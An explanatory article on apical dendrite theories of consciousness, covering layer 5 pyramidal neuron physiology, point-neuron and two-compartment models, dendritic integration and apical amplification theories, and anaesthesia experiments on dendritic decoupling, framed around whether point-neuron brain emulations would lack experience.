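# Apical dendrite theories of consciousness and whether point-neuron brain emulations would lose experience

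## What is an apical dendrite, and what is a point neuron?

Apical dendrite theories of consciousness tie conscious experience in mammals to an event in which a single cell of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, combines inputs that reach it in two places. These cells are large pyramidal neurons. Each receives inputs on one set of branches around its cell body and on another set near the surface of the brain, at the end of a long trunk called the apical dendrite. In a rat, the two sets are most of a millimetre apart.

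A point neuron is a model neuron that leaves out the branches and treats the cell as one simple unit. Larkum (2013) remarked in *A cellular mechanism for cortical associations* that most computer models of the cortex still treat neurons this way. Brain emulation aims to reproduce a particular brain in software. If experience depends on what happens between the two ends of a pyramidal neuron, an emulation made of point neurons might have none. That depends on whether the theories are true, whether a point neuron can do what the dendrite does, and whether doing the same thing is enough for experience.

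### The layer 5 pyramidal neuron

A neuron receives signals at contacts called synapses, most of them on its branching dendrites, and sends signals out along a single fibre, the axon. The outgoing signal, called a spike or action potential, is a brief, all-or-none jump in voltage that starts near the cell body, where the axon begins.

Anatomists divide the cortex into six layers, numbered from the surface inward. Pyramidal neurons make up 70–80% of its cells, and the ones most relevant here are in the lower part of layer 5. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* (Ramaswamy and Markram, 2015) describes their standard form in rodents. The cell body is roughly triangular, and basal dendrites spread from its base. The apical dendrite rises from the tip of the cell body towards the surface, gives off thin side branches on the way, and ends in layer 1 in a tuft of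 fine branches. The axon runs to other cortical cells and, outside the cortex, to the thalamus, striatum and brainstem, so these cells are a main route by which the cortex acts on the rest of the brain.

In rodents each such cell has about 10,000 synapses, according to *Burst control*, a modelling paper on the same neurons, and only about a fifth of them come from the local circuit. Among the long-range inputs, feedforward signals, which come from the senses or from areas nearer the senses, end mostly in the middle layers of the cortex. Feedback signals, which come from areas further along the chain of processing, end mostly in the outer layers. For example, *Physiology of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* notes that a higher visual area next to the mouse's primary visual cortex sends axons back into the upper layers of the primary area. The tuft therefore receives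 mostly feedback, while the basal dendrites receive mostly feedforward input, along with much input from neighbouring cells. According to Larkum, only about 10% of the input to layer 1 comes from nearby neurons.

The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, contributes to both streams. Some of its nuclei relay sensory signals, and thick-tufted cells in the whisker region of rodent cortex receive some of those signals directly from the thalamus, according to *Sensing and processing whisker deflections in rodents*. Other nuclei, called the higher-order thalamus, get their main input from the cortex and project back to it, with dense endings in layer 1.

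Not every cell in layer 5 looks like this. In the mouse visual cortex, *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology* puts thick-tufted cells at about 17% of the layer. Ramaswamy and Markram also describe Meynert cells, large layer 5 cells in the primary visual cortex whose apical dendrites usually end without a thick tuft. Trunk length seems to matter too. According to Phillips, Bachmann and colleagues in *Cellular psychology*, tuft input in the rat visual cortex can amplify a cell's output only if the trunk is at least about half a millimetre long. Human trunks tend to be longer, but nearly all the direct electrical evidence comes from rodents.

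### A spike that travels backwards

A dendrite leaks current, so a voltage change at the tuft shrinks on its way down the trunk. If the trunk were only a leaky cable, feedback would arrive where input has the least effect on the cell's firing.

The neuron has a second place where spikes can start, near the top of the trunk, around the point where the tuft begins. The membrane there is rich in calcium channels. If the voltage rises far enough, the channels open, and the calcium that enters raises the voltage further, producing a dendritic calcium spike. This spike can last up to 50 milliseconds in a brain slice, far longer than an ordinary sodium spike, and the current it sends down the trunk makes the axon fire a burst of spikes. But the threshold for a calcium spike is high, and tuft input alone often fails to trigger one.

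Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, found how the cell body helps the tuft cross that threshold. They cut slices from the touch area of rat cortex and placed up to three fine electrodes on a single layer 5 pyramidal neuron, one at the cell body and the others along the apical dendrite. The electrodes could inject current and record voltage.

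In the neuron they illustrate, they gave a small pulse, shaped like the effect of synaptic input, 770 micrometres up the dendrite. It moved the voltage at the cell body by 1.4 millivolts and caused no spike anywhere. A pulse at the cell body caused one spike. When they gave the same two pulses 5 milliseconds apart, the cell produced a calcium spike and a burst. To get a similar calcium spike from the dendrite alone, they needed four times as much current there.

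The sequence runs as follows:

1. Input near the cell body brings the axon to threshold, and it fires a sodium spike.
2. The spike travels out along the axon and also back up the apical trunk, where it becomes smaller and broader.
3. It reaches the calcium zone within a few milliseconds and adds to whatever voltage the tuft input has already produced there.
4. Together they cross the threshold for a calcium spike, which neither would have crossed alone.
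5. Current from the calcium spike flows down to the axon, which fires once or twice more in quick succession.

Larkum and colleagues named this backpropagation-activated calcium spike firing, or BAC firing. It occurred in all 27 neurons they tested, including 21 that fired regularly, without bursts, when current entered only at the cell body. On average the backward spike halved the dendritic current needed for a calcium spike, and the burst had two or three spikes at about 100 per second. The threshold for a calcium spike was lowest when the dendritic pulse began 5 milliseconds after the pulse at the cell body, and it rose steeply with longer delays. At delays between 10 and 130 milliseconds, it was slightly higher than with no backward spike.

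The researchers worked on small pieces of tissue and mostly used injected current in place of synaptic input. When they stimulated real fibres in layer 1 instead, the pairing produced a full calcium spike in three of ten neurons. In the other seven, the calcium spike was weaker or absent. They then used drugs to reduce inhibition, the action of cells that make their neighbours less likely to fire, and the calcium spike appeared in all three cells tested with the drugs.

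Inhibition controls the whole mechanism. In five out of five trials with connected pairs of cells, input from one inhibitory neuron abolished the calcium spike and its burst but left the first spike at the cell body intact. Stronger inhibition blocked the calcium spike even when the inhibition came 400 milliseconds earlier. So a pyramidal neuron can keep responding to feedforward input while its tuft has no effect on its output. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, define coupling as the degree to which activity in the dendrite spreads to the cell body. Decoupling is the loss of that spread, and the difference between the two states is central to some theories of consciousness.

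Real input is a noisy stream in which neat pairs of pulses are rare. Larkum's 2013 article reports that the mechanism behaves in much the same way with such input. The cell's firing rate rises much more steeply with input to the cell body when the tuft receives even a little input of its own. So once feedforward input has made the cell fire, the cell is very sensitive to feedback.

### NMDA spikes in the thin branches

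In the 1999 experiment, an electrode injected current into the thick part of the dendrite. Synaptic input to the tuft arrives further out, on thin branches, and reaches the calcium zone mostly through another kind of local spike.

The NMDA receptor is a channel found at many excitatory synapses. It passes current only when the transmitter glutamate has bound to it and the local voltage is high enough to drive out a magnesium ion that plugs its pore. When several neighbouring synapses are active at once, current through their other receptors raises the voltage and unplugs some NMDA channels. Current through these channels raises the voltage further and unplugs more, producing an NMDA spike. *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model* (Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues, 2011) gives the spike's size as about 40–50 millivolts and its duration as 50–100 milliseconds.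 Because the spike needs glutamate, it tends to stay where the active synapses are.

For *Synaptic Integration in Tuft Dendrites of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons* (2009), Larkum, Nevian and colleagues recorded directly from these thin branches. A local spike lost on average 86% of its size travelling from one branch to another. Blocking NMDA receptors with a drug abolished the spikes, while blocking sodium and calcium channels made little difference. The thin branches also did not readily produce calcium spikes of their own. Injected current triggered one in 39 of 43 attempts near the base of the tuft but in only 4 of 36 further out.

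A single NMDA spike never reached the calcium threshold in 20 tests. NMDA spikes in two branches together could reach it, as could one NMDA spike plus an ordinary synaptic response in a second branch. An NMDA spike also reduced the extra current needed at the calcium zone from about 820 to 260 picoamperes.

The team had to use a computer model to estimate how many synapses this takes. About nine active synapses near the tip of a branch were enough for an NMDA spike, while more than forty were needed closer to the trunk. About 117 synapses scattered over the whole tuft, 2.9% of those present, set off a calcium spike. With NMDA receptors switched off in the model, the outermost branches would have needed more synapses than they have. Figures from other models are of the same order for a single branch. An NMDA spike took more than about 15 synapses in *Glutamate-Bound NMDARs Arising from In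 Vivo-like Network Activity Extend Spatio-temporal Integration*, and 19 in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, which models a cell from layer 2 or 3 of the human cortex.

Feedback that arrives at the tuft meets three thresholds on its way to the cell's output: first for NMDA spikes in the thin branches, then for a calcium spike at the top of the trunk, and finally for sodium spikes at the axon. The backward-traveling spike reported in 1999 lowers the threshold for the calcium spike.

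### The point neuron as an equation

A point neuron has one voltage and no branches. The most common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

C dV/dt = −g (V − E) + I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane and t is time. C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge it takes to change the voltage. E is the resting voltage, and g is the leak conductance, which sets how strongly the cell returns to rest. I is the total input current from all synapses. The equation gives how fast the voltage changes as input raises or lowers it and the leak returns it toward E.

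A separate rule produces spikes. When V reaches a threshold θ, the program records a spike, resets V to a fixed lower value, and may hold it there for a few milliseconds. Under a constant current I, V approaches E + I/g, so the model neuron fires repeatedly if I is greater than g(θ − E) and otherwise stays silent. The ratio C/g is the time constant, which is roughly how long an input continues to affect V.

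The equation simplifies the neuron by leaving out where each input arrives, so a synapse in layer 1 and a synapse beside the cell body differ only in how much they add to I. *Nonlinear Dendritic Coincidence Detection for Supervised Learning* notes that experiments on pyramidal cells revealed behaviour that point models could not account for.

### A second voltage

The smallest step towards a real pyramidal neuron is to give the apical dendrite a voltage of its own. With subscript 1 for the cell body and 2 for the apical dendrite, the equations become:

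C₁ dV₁/dt = −g₁ (V₁ − E₁) + I₁ − g₁₂ (V₁ − V₂)

C₂ dV₂/dt = −g₂ (V₂ − E₂) + I₂ + J − g₁₂ (V₂ − V₁)

The first line is the point-neuron equation with one added term, the current that flows between the two compartments. The coupling conductance, g₁₂, determines how easily that current flows. The same term appears in the second line with the voltages swapped, because current that leaves one compartment enters the other. Feedforward input goes into I₁ and feedback into I₂.

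If g₁₂ is zero, the dendrite has no effect on the cell body, and the first line describes an ordinary point neuron. If g₁₂ is very large, the two voltages cannot differ, so adding the lines gives one equation with one voltage and a total input of I₁ + I₂, which also describes a single-compartment cell. The cell integrates input in two separate places only when g₁₂ is between these extremes.

J stands for the currents that let the dendrite do more than passively leak charge. *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics capturing brain-state specific apical-amplification* (Pastorelli, Yegenoglu and colleagues, 2025) includes a calcium current whose channels open as V₂ rises, producing the calcium spike, and a potassium current that grows as calcium builds up, ending the spike. The backward spike has to be added separately, because an integrate-and-fire cell only records that a spike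 occurred and then resets, so there is no real pulse to flow through g₁₂. The model therefore briefly raises V₂ shortly after each spike at the cell body. It also uses a more elaborate version of the first line, in which firing makes the cell less excitable. The model has a few tens of parameters, and the team set them with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varied candidate settings and selected those that came closest to the behaviour they wanted.

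A detailed multicompartment model extends the same idea by dividing a reconstruction of a real neuron's branches into tens to thousands of short pieces. Each piece has its own voltage equation, with a coupling term for every piece it touches, and its own mixture of ion channels and synapses. Unlike a two-compartment model, it can represent separate thin branches that can each produce their own NMDA spike, and voltages that shrink with distance along the dendrite.

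It also adds many more things to get right. In their 2009 model, Larkum and colleagues gave the tuft a tenth of the trunk's potassium channel density and concentrated the calcium channels in a zone 500–800 micrometres from the cell body. When they spread the calcium channels evenly through the tuft instead, the model produced either no calcium spikes or a series of ripples, whatever they did with the potassium channels.

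### Emulation and the choice of detail

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain. Its builders would use measurements of that brain's structure to try to reproduce its processing, including whatever makes its memories and habits different from another brain's. A general simulation of cortex, with typical cells and wiring, is easier to build.

Builders of any emulation have to decide what to leave out, and some models are less detailed than point-neuron models. Pastorelli and colleagues mention models on the scale of the whole human brain in which one set of equations represents the average activity of a population of cells. Such models can switch between the irregular activity of waking and the slow waves of deep sleep, but they cannot show which individual neurons and synapses hold a particular memory. An emulation of a particular person would presumably need that detail,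 which is a reason to model at least single neurons.

Modeling a neuron as more than a point takes more computation, since each compartment has its own equations, and more measurement. A map of which cells connect to which would be enough to lay out a network of point neurons, but detailed cells also require the position of each synapse on the branches and some estimate of where the ion channels are. Modelers usually justify using simpler models on the grounds that the omitted detail doesn't affect the processing they want to reproduce. That is an empirical claim about the brain, and it could be right for one type of cell and wrong for another.

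### State and contents

Research on apical dendrites distinguishes the state of consciousness from its contents. The state, or level, is whether and to what degree a person is conscious, for example when awake or under a general anaesthetic. The contents are what the person is conscious of, such as a face, a pain or a line of thought. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* (2018), which is about how anaesthetics work, draws this distinction but describes a clean division between conscious and unconscious states as a simplification.

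The contents of consciousness can change while the state stays the same. If an experimenter flashes a picture and immediately shows another, a viewer who is wide awake and paying attention may never see the first. Anaesthetics can affect the state, the contents, or both. The 2018 article takes up a classification by George Mashour and Anthony Hudetz in which dexmedetomidine lowers the level of consciousness by acting on arousal systems below the cortex, ketamine mainly reduces or distorts the contents, and propofol does both.

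Being conscious is also different from being awake. A dreamer is asleep and largely cut off from the senses, but still has experiences, often vivid ones.

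## What do the apical dendrite theories say about consciousness?

Two closely related theories give the apical dendrite a central part in consciousness. Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki, Matthew Larkum and Talis Bachmann developed dendritic integration theory, which is mainly about why people lose all the contents of consciousness when they lose the state of being conscious. William Phillips and several co-workers developed the theory of apical amplification, which is mainly about why people who are awake become conscious of only some of what their brains process. The groups share members, including Bachmann, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

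The suspicion that these cells matter is much older. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal called cortical pyramidal neurons "psychic cells" in 1899. In 1994, as Suzuki and Aru recall, Francis Crick and Christof Koch wondered which neurons' activity correlates with awareness. Their "very simplistic answer" was the large layer 5 cells that "fire in bursts and project outside the cortical system", and they added that it would be marvellous if this were true.

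### Two loops that meet in one cell

Researchers who study the state of consciousness have mostly looked at the thalamus. Stimulating one of its nuclei can wake mice from deep sleep and anaesthesia, and injuries to similar regions can leave patients unconscious with their sensory pathways fairly intact. Researchers who study the contents of consciousness have mostly looked at the cortex. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, objected to this division and argued that state and contents always occur together. Nobody under general anaesthesia experiences the taste of coconut, and a healthy person who is conscious is always conscious of something.

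Aru and colleagues proposed that the state and contents of consciousness depend on each other because layer 5 pyramidal neurons receive input from, and send output to, two loops of brain activity. The cortico-cortical loop carries signals forward and back between areas of the cortex. The thalamo-cortical loop runs from the cortex to the higher-order thalamus and back. (They use an older name, the non-specific thalamus, for roughly the same cells.)

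Suppose one of these cells is responding to a touch while feedback from other cortical areas arrives at its tuft. If the cell is coupled, the tuft input reaches the cell body and turns single spikes into a burst. The burst goes to the higher-order thalamus and the cell's other targets. Fibres from this part of the thalamus spread widely over the cortex, so bursts from a few patches could reach the whole system. Some of the activity returns to the apical dendrites where it began. Aru and colleagues cite an experiment in which layer 5 cells in the primary touch area activated the secondary touch area. The effect disappeared when the experimenters silenced the thalamic nucleus between the two, although the areas are also directly connected.

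In a decoupled cell, feedback stops at the apical dendrite and no longer affects the cell's output. If enough cells decouple, activity can still spread locally within the cortex but cannot engage the larger loops, and the widespread activity that accompanies consciousness stops.

Aru and colleagues also use this idea to explain why a waking brain does so much unconsciously. They propose that processing stays unconscious if it bypasses layer 5 pyramidal neurons, or if the tufts of those neurons contribute too little. This would include signals that flow forward through the upper layers of the cortex. It would also include processing in the cerebellum and basal ganglia, which help to control movement, because they work outside the loop and only their results can enter it.

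### What keeps a cell coupled

In 2019 the group did not specify which part of the cell changes with the state of consciousness. By 2025 Suzuki and Aru had a candidate, the metabotropic receptors on the apical dendrite. When a transmitter binds to a metabotropic receptor, the receptor starts a chain of chemical signals inside the cell rather than opening a channel itself. These signals can change how the membrane behaves.

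Suzuki and Aru single out two families of these receptors, one for glutamate and one for acetylcholine. Some of the glutamate receptors release calcium from stores inside the cell. Suzuki and Aru suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that this calcium may regulate coupling. They conclude that the receptors "serve as the switch of consciousness", because the receptors control whether feedback travels down the dendrite to the cell body.

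On this account, the higher-order thalamus passes activity on to other parts of the cortex, and its input to the apical dendrites helps keep the cells in the coupled state. Coupled cells excite the thalamus in turn, so the loop could sustain itself, and a disturbance in the cortex or the thalamus could stop it. That would explain why interventions in either place can change the state of consciousness.

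Suzuki and Aru are cautious about how much the thalamus alone contributes to consciousness. Electrical stimulation of the central thalamus has only partly restored consciousness in patients with severe brain damage and in anaesthetised monkeys. They speculate that the thalamus and brainstem affect consciousness largely by changing coupling in the cortex.

Storm, Klink and colleagues, including Aru and Larkum, list six observations that support the theory in *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness* (2024). The observations come mainly from rodents. Three of them rest on a single study: that anaesthesia decouples the cells, that silencing the higher-order thalamus also decouples them, and that neuromodulators control coupling.

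### Apical amplification

The argument for apical amplification starts with evidence from people who are awake. A picture or word that someone does not consciously see still activates the brain areas that would process it if it were seen, sometimes including areas that process a word's meaning. The response is usually weaker than when the person consciously sees the stimulus, even if the stimulus is no weaker. In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye gets a different picture, and the viewer sees them alternately even though neither picture changes.

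Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021), in *Apical amplification*, infer that some process in the brain must amplify content before it becomes conscious, and they propose that apical dendrites do this. They call this amplification a "conscious-status awarding" mechanism. In their account, the content, such as the orientation of an edge, comes from feedforward input near the cell body, and the dendrite determines whether the cell signals it strongly enough for the person to experience it.

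The argument is weakest where it infers a dendritic mechanism from amplification. A response could also grow because neurons in a circuit excite one another more, with no special event inside any of them. The case for a cellular mechanism therefore depends on whether dendrites can do something that extra excitation cannot.

Marvan and colleagues think apical dendrites can amplify a neuron's message without altering it. For example, a visual neuron that fires when it detects a vertical edge may also receive signals about a sound, a goal or a threat through the tuft of its apical dendrite. If the cell added these signals to its visual input, it might fire with no edge present, and the cells it projects to would receive the same signal as if there were one. In apical amplification, tuft input causes no spikes on its own but strengthens the response to an edge that the cell has already detected.

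Apical dendrite theories formally define amplification as the use of one set of inputs to change how well a cell transmits information about another set, without transmitting information specifically about the first. They also hold that the apical dendrite sums its inputs into a single value, so the cell's output does not show the separate sources. It seems right that the output carries no information about the separate sources, but it is less certain that it carries none about their sum. If a receiving cell could distinguish a burst from a single spike, the burst would indicate that the apical tuft had been active, but not which inputs had activated it.

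Phillips and others first developed Coherent Infomax, a mathematical theory of cortical processing in which some inputs determine what a cell signals and others provide context. Experiments later suggested that apical dendrites could receive the contextual inputs.

Amplifying every signal would be useless, and positive feedback could get out of control. Marvan and colleagues propose that two kinds of inhibitory cell select which signals are amplified. SOM cells steadily inhibit the apical dendrites, while VIP cells inhibit the SOM cells and so release the few pyramidal neurons whose signals matter at the moment. In binocular rivalry, both pictures reach the cortex, and the changing balance of inhibition would determine which one is amplified.

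Both theories explain backward masking, in which a second picture erases a first one from experience, in much the same way. Marvan and colleagues estimate that feedforward signals reach the relevant cells within about 80 milliseconds, while the contextual and arousal signals that a picture sets off take 100–250 milliseconds. If the second picture follows about 70 milliseconds after the first, the boost started by the first arrives just as the cells are responding to the second. The second picture then gets the boost instead of the first, as Aru and colleagues also say.

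The timing of masking does little to test this explanation. Other experiments suggest that masking can affect a picture up to 450 milliseconds after it appears, and Marvan and colleagues explain this delay by supposing that the feedback comes from further away.

### Amplification, isolation and drive

Work on apical function distinguishes three modes of coupling, and Phillips and colleagues stress that the cellular mechanisms operate differently across states from deep sleep to wakefulness.

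- In *apical amplification*, tuft input cannot make the cell fire but strengthens its response to feedforward input. This is the mode of ordinary waking perception.
- In *apical isolation*, tuft input has no effect on the cell's output, whatever else the cell receives. This is the mode of deep sleep and general anaesthesia.
- In *apical drive*, tuft input makes the cell fire by itself. This is the mode proposed for dreaming, and Marvan and colleagues extend it to imagery and hallucinations.

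The two-compartment model of Pastorelli and colleagues is an attempt to reproduce all three.

Apical drive would explain why a dreamt face looks like a face. The cells that fire are the ones that normally respond to faces, and their targets receive much the same spikes as in waking life. But a dreamer has little feedforward input to amplify, so amplification in the strict sense cannot be necessary for all experience. Marvan and colleagues restrict their main claim to waking experience. A broader condition, that tuft input affects the cell's output, could cover both waking and dreaming.

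Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the behaviour of large numbers of neurons at once, move the brain between these modes. Noradrenaline reduces a leak of current in the apical dendrite, which lowers the threshold for a calcium spike. Acetylcholine helps connect the dendrite to the cell body and makes VIP cells more active, which reduces inhibition of the tufts. Marvan and colleagues argue that several such systems overlap and that the brain can do without some of them. For instance, the noradrenaline system fails during cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle control, but the person remains conscious.

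The evidence for the dreaming mode is less settled than the threefold scheme implies. Marvan and colleagues attribute dreams to apical drive and say that acetylcholine is highest during dreaming. But elsewhere in the same article they write that apical input has "little or no effect in REM and slow-wave sleep" and link this to low acetylcholine and noradrenaline. People report vivid dreams most often from REM sleep, so these statements are hard to reconcile unless they apply to different cells or moments. If tufts had no effect on output during vivid dreams, dreaming would be a counterexample to the claim that experience needs coupling.

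### Where the two theories part

Each theory covers both the state of consciousness and its contents. Aru and colleagues begin with the state and argue that it controls the contents because both depend on the same cells. Marvan and colleagues begin with particular contents. They propose that the neuromodulators that maintain wakefulness prepare the dendrites for amplification, and that the inputs to particular tufts then determine what a person experiences.

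They also disagree about what the cell does with its two inputs. According to Storm and colleagues, dendritic integration theory holds that layer 5 cells amplify the match between feedforward and feedback signals. Marvan and colleagues reject the idea that the signals match in content. Tufts receive input from the amygdala, for example, which is involved in emotion, and nothing in that input could match the orientation of an edge. In their view, excitation only has to arrive at both ends of the cell at about the same time. Marvan and colleagues still describe the theories as complementary.

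The theories also differ in which cells they choose. If they had to pick one type, Aru and colleagues would pick the thick-tufted cells of lower layer 5, which project heavily to the higher-order thalamus. They admit that in rodents, the layer 5 cells with the strongest connections to other cortical areas seem to be mostly in the upper part of the layer, so perhaps no single type of cell belongs fully to both loops. They reply that thick-tufted cells at least receive long-range cortical input on their tufts, but concede that direct evidence for this is scarce and that almost nothing is known about where human layer 5 cells project. Marvan and colleagues treat thick-tufted cells as the best-studied example of a larger class. They hold that amplification can happen wherever the cortex represents perceptual content and has cells with two sites of integration.

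### Necessary, sufficient or enabling

What the theories imply about a brain model without dendrites depends on how strong a claim their authors make, and the wording varies.

Aru and colleagues (2019) made the boldest statement, predicting that "cortical processing that does not include L5p neurons will be unconscious" (L5p means layer 5 pyramidal). This implies that the cells are necessary for consciousness, at least in a brain like a mammal's. In the subtitle of *Representational 'touch' and modulatory 'retouch'*, Bachmann (2021) also describes two processes in the interaction of thalamus and cortex as "necessary".

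Marvan and colleagues call the cellular mechanisms "necessary for the network dynamics of which our full-blown human perceptual experience consists". They "do not assume that perceptual experience occurs at the cellular level". On their view, the dendrite is necessary for experience because the network dynamics that make up experience depend on it.

Storm and colleagues are more cautious still, writing that dendritic integration is "probably an enabling condition for large-scale integration" across the brain. But in *Dendritic Integration Theory*, a talk abstract, Larkum makes the stronger claim that the "flexible integration of different data streams" inside single cells is what sets conscious processing apart.

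These formulations have different implications for a system that spreads activity through the brain without this coupling. Such a system might lose nothing if coupling matters only because it lets activity spread. But if combining the two streams inside each cell is part of what makes processing conscious, the system would lack something essential. Larkum is an author of both the cautious statement and the stronger one, so the two positions don't belong to cleanly separate groups of researchers.

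None of these formulations makes coupling sufficient for consciousness. Larkum's slices of rat cortex produced the burst in a dish, but neither theory implies that a slice has experiences. Coupling must also occur in a working network that receives suitable input and in which the thalamus takes part.

The theory can claim necessity only for the kinds of consciousness that involve the cortex. Suzuki and Aru acknowledge that cats and rats without a cortex behave like intact animals, with minor exceptions, and that people with epilepsy have remained conscious after surgeons removed large parts of their cortex. The surgical cases do little to weaken the claim of necessity, because the remaining cortex still has layer 5 cells. The animals are harder to explain, though their behaviour alone does not establish that they have experiences. Suzuki and Aru set this debate aside and argue that at least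 some kinds of consciousness probably involve the cortex.

### A cellular layer beneath the network theories

Most neuroscientific theories of consciousness are about large networks and take the behaviour of single cells for granted. The mechanism in each of the two dendritic theories is intended as something that network theories can build on.

According to **global neuronal workspace theory**, many specialised parts of the brain work in parallel and unconsciously. A content becomes conscious when it sets off ignition, a sudden, widespread increase in activity that makes it available across the brain for reasoning, memory and report. Storm and colleagues argue that ignition requires layer 5 cells to be coupled, and that decoupling the cells in frontal and parietal cortex would make the workspace collapse. Marvan and colleagues add that receiving cells benefit if the broadcast arrives at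 the tuft, because it can then indicate whether a cell's own signal is relevant without replacing that signal.

**Recurrent processing theory**, which Victor Lamme developed from research on vision, holds that experience arises when higher sensory areas send signals back to lower ones. But some feedback continues in people who appear to be unconscious, so feedback alone seems not to be enough. According to dendritic integration theory, the missing condition may be that the returning signals must also affect the output of the cells that receive them. Marvan and colleagues add that a loop in which every stage drives the next can become increasingly overexcited. If the feedback at one stage can only amplify, the loop cannot keep itself going without outside input.

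**Integrated information theory.** Giulio Tononi's theory identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects within a physical system, and measures how far that structure forms a whole with a quantity called Φ (phi). Suzuki and Aru cite modelling work in which interfering with dendritic integration drastically reduced the system's range of causes and effects. So decoupling should lower Φ. However, integrated information theory fits the dendritic theories less closely than the other two do. It considers all the states a system could be in, including what its silent neurons could do, whereas the dendritic theories are about activity that actually occurs. Marvan and colleagues also insist that context stays separate from the signal it amplifies, which is not what integration ordinarily means.

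The network theories differ in which kind of consciousness they try to explain. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which a person can use and report some content, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience. Workspace theorists concentrate on access consciousness, while the other two theories are mainly about phenomenal consciousness. Storm and colleagues say dendritic integration theory offers mechanisms for both.

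They conclude that its mechanisms fit "any theory of consciousness that relies on such large-scale integration". Because they fit so many theories, proof that coupling is essential in mammals would not show which network theory is true. If one of them is true, coupling may matter only because it is how mammals produce whatever that theory takes experience to be.

### Is coupling only a switch?

Critics can object that even a complete understanding of coupling might not tell us what consciousness is. Even if the dendritic theories are right that coupling turns consciousness on and off, it may be only a condition for experience, as a supply of oxygen is.

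Storm and colleagues raise a general form of this objection against every theory they review. Once a theory has described the mechanisms, "one may still ask" why they would give rise to consciousness. Storm and colleagues accept this as a serious criticism and do not claim to have answered it. They admit that current theories have too few constraints, and hope that more evidence and the best-supported parts of several theories will gradually narrow the gap.

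The dendritic theories can reply that oxygen is equally necessary for every experience and doesn't determine whether someone sees a face or a house. By contrast, the cells in which Aru and colleagues locate the switch also carry the contents of experience, and Marvan and colleagues think that amplification selects among contents from moment to moment. This ties the mechanism much more closely to experience than a general on-off control would be. The objection still stands, because a mechanism that switched on each experience separately would not explain experience itself.

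Marvan and colleagues seem to accept as much when they describe amplification as the first, cellular stage of a larger set of mechanisms that make content conscious. Suzuki and Aru instead defend their theory by arguing that it is testable in a way that many abstract theories are not, because experimenters can intervene in the dendrite and see what happens. Suzuki and Aru also expect the research to be useful "even if this particular hypothesis eventually turns out to be incorrect".

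## Do anaesthesia and sleep disconnect the dendrite from the cell body?

If coupling switches consciousness on and off, layer 5 pyramidal neurons should decouple whenever an animal loses consciousness. Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum tested this in anaesthetised mice in 2020, and much of the case for dendritic integration theory still rests on their experiment. Later work on anaesthesia and sleep has also found mismatches between dendrites and cell bodies, but some of these occur in states in which people have vivid experiences.

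### Lighting up the tuft

Anaesthesia quietens many of the areas that send feedback to the tuft. If a cell then fires less, its dendrite may have stopped passing signals on, or it may be receiving fewer signals to pass on. Suzuki and Larkum therefore supplied the input themselves using optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons light-sensitive channels so that light raises the voltage of the membrane it falls on.

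The light had to reach the tufts but not the cell bodies below them, so the researchers used a thin optical probe with a right-angled prism. *Double-μPeriscope, a tool for multilayer optical recordings, optogenetic stimulations or both* describes this probe as a way to send light into a single layer of the cortex. The researchers also measured the electric field in the tissue along the apical dendrites to follow the signal from the tufts towards the cell bodies.

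Suzuki and Aru recount that in awake mice, shining light on the tufts quickly made the cells fire. Under anaesthesia, the signal faded on its way down the dendrite and produced few spikes or none. All three anaesthetics had this effect: isoflurane, urethane, and a mixture of ketamine and xylazine.

Suzuki and Larkum decoupled the dendrites as anaesthesia did in two other ways, according to the Einstein Center for Neurosciences Berlin's summary of the experiment, *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*. One was to block metabotropic glutamate receptors and muscarinic receptors, which are metabotropic receptors for acetylcholine, and the other was to silence the higher-order thalamus. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* adds that they silenced the thalamus's posteromedial nucleus with muscimol, a drug that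 imitates the brain's main inhibitory transmitter.

Because light supplied the stimulus, silencing the thalamus could not have removed it and must instead have changed how the cells responded. Thalamic fibres may activate the metabotropic receptors, or they may keep the dendrite's voltage close enough to threshold for the light to trigger a spike.

This second possibility also makes the result with anaesthetics harder to interpret. An anaesthetised dendrite probably receives less background input than a waking one, so the same light may start from a lower voltage and fall short of the threshold for a calcium spike. Nothing would then be wrong with the dendrite itself, and it would couple to the cell body again as soon as its normal input returned. The light is also an artificial stimulus that raises the voltage over much of the tuft at once, whereas natural feedback arrives at scattered synapses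 over time.

### Is the whole cell less responsive?

Evidence from urethane counts against another explanation, that anaesthetised neurons respond weakly to everything. *Translaminar recurrence from layer 5 suppresses superficial cortical layers* used light to drive layer 5 cells in the same mice before and after giving them urethane. It found no detectable difference between the two states in the rise in layer 5 firing or in the resulting fall in activity in the layers above. So a strongly driven layer 5 cell can still fire and affect its neighbours under urethane, which fits the theory's claim that local activity survives decoupling.

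Sensory signals that arrive near the cell body still make pyramidal neurons fire under anaesthesia. Suzuki and Aru think this difference between the two ends of the cell explains why anaesthetics disrupt feedback between brain areas but leave feedforward signals relatively unchanged.

Studies of people show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) reviews brain imaging of volunteers under propofol, a common intravenous anaesthetic. Propofol weakened connections within frontal and parietal networks, and between the cortex and the thalamus, but had less effect on low-level auditory and visual networks. Electrodes inside the skull showed that small groups of cortical neurons could still fire at certain phases of a slow wave, but the timing was no longer well coordinated across areas.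 This fits a loss of feedback but does not show that dendrites caused it, and Suzuki and Larkum did not test propofol.

Not every anaesthetic acts only on the route from the dendrite to the cell body. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons* attributes part of this inhaled anaesthetic's effect to a potassium channel that changes the cell's currents below the threshold for a spike. Such an effect could weaken the cell's response to any input, including feedforward input.

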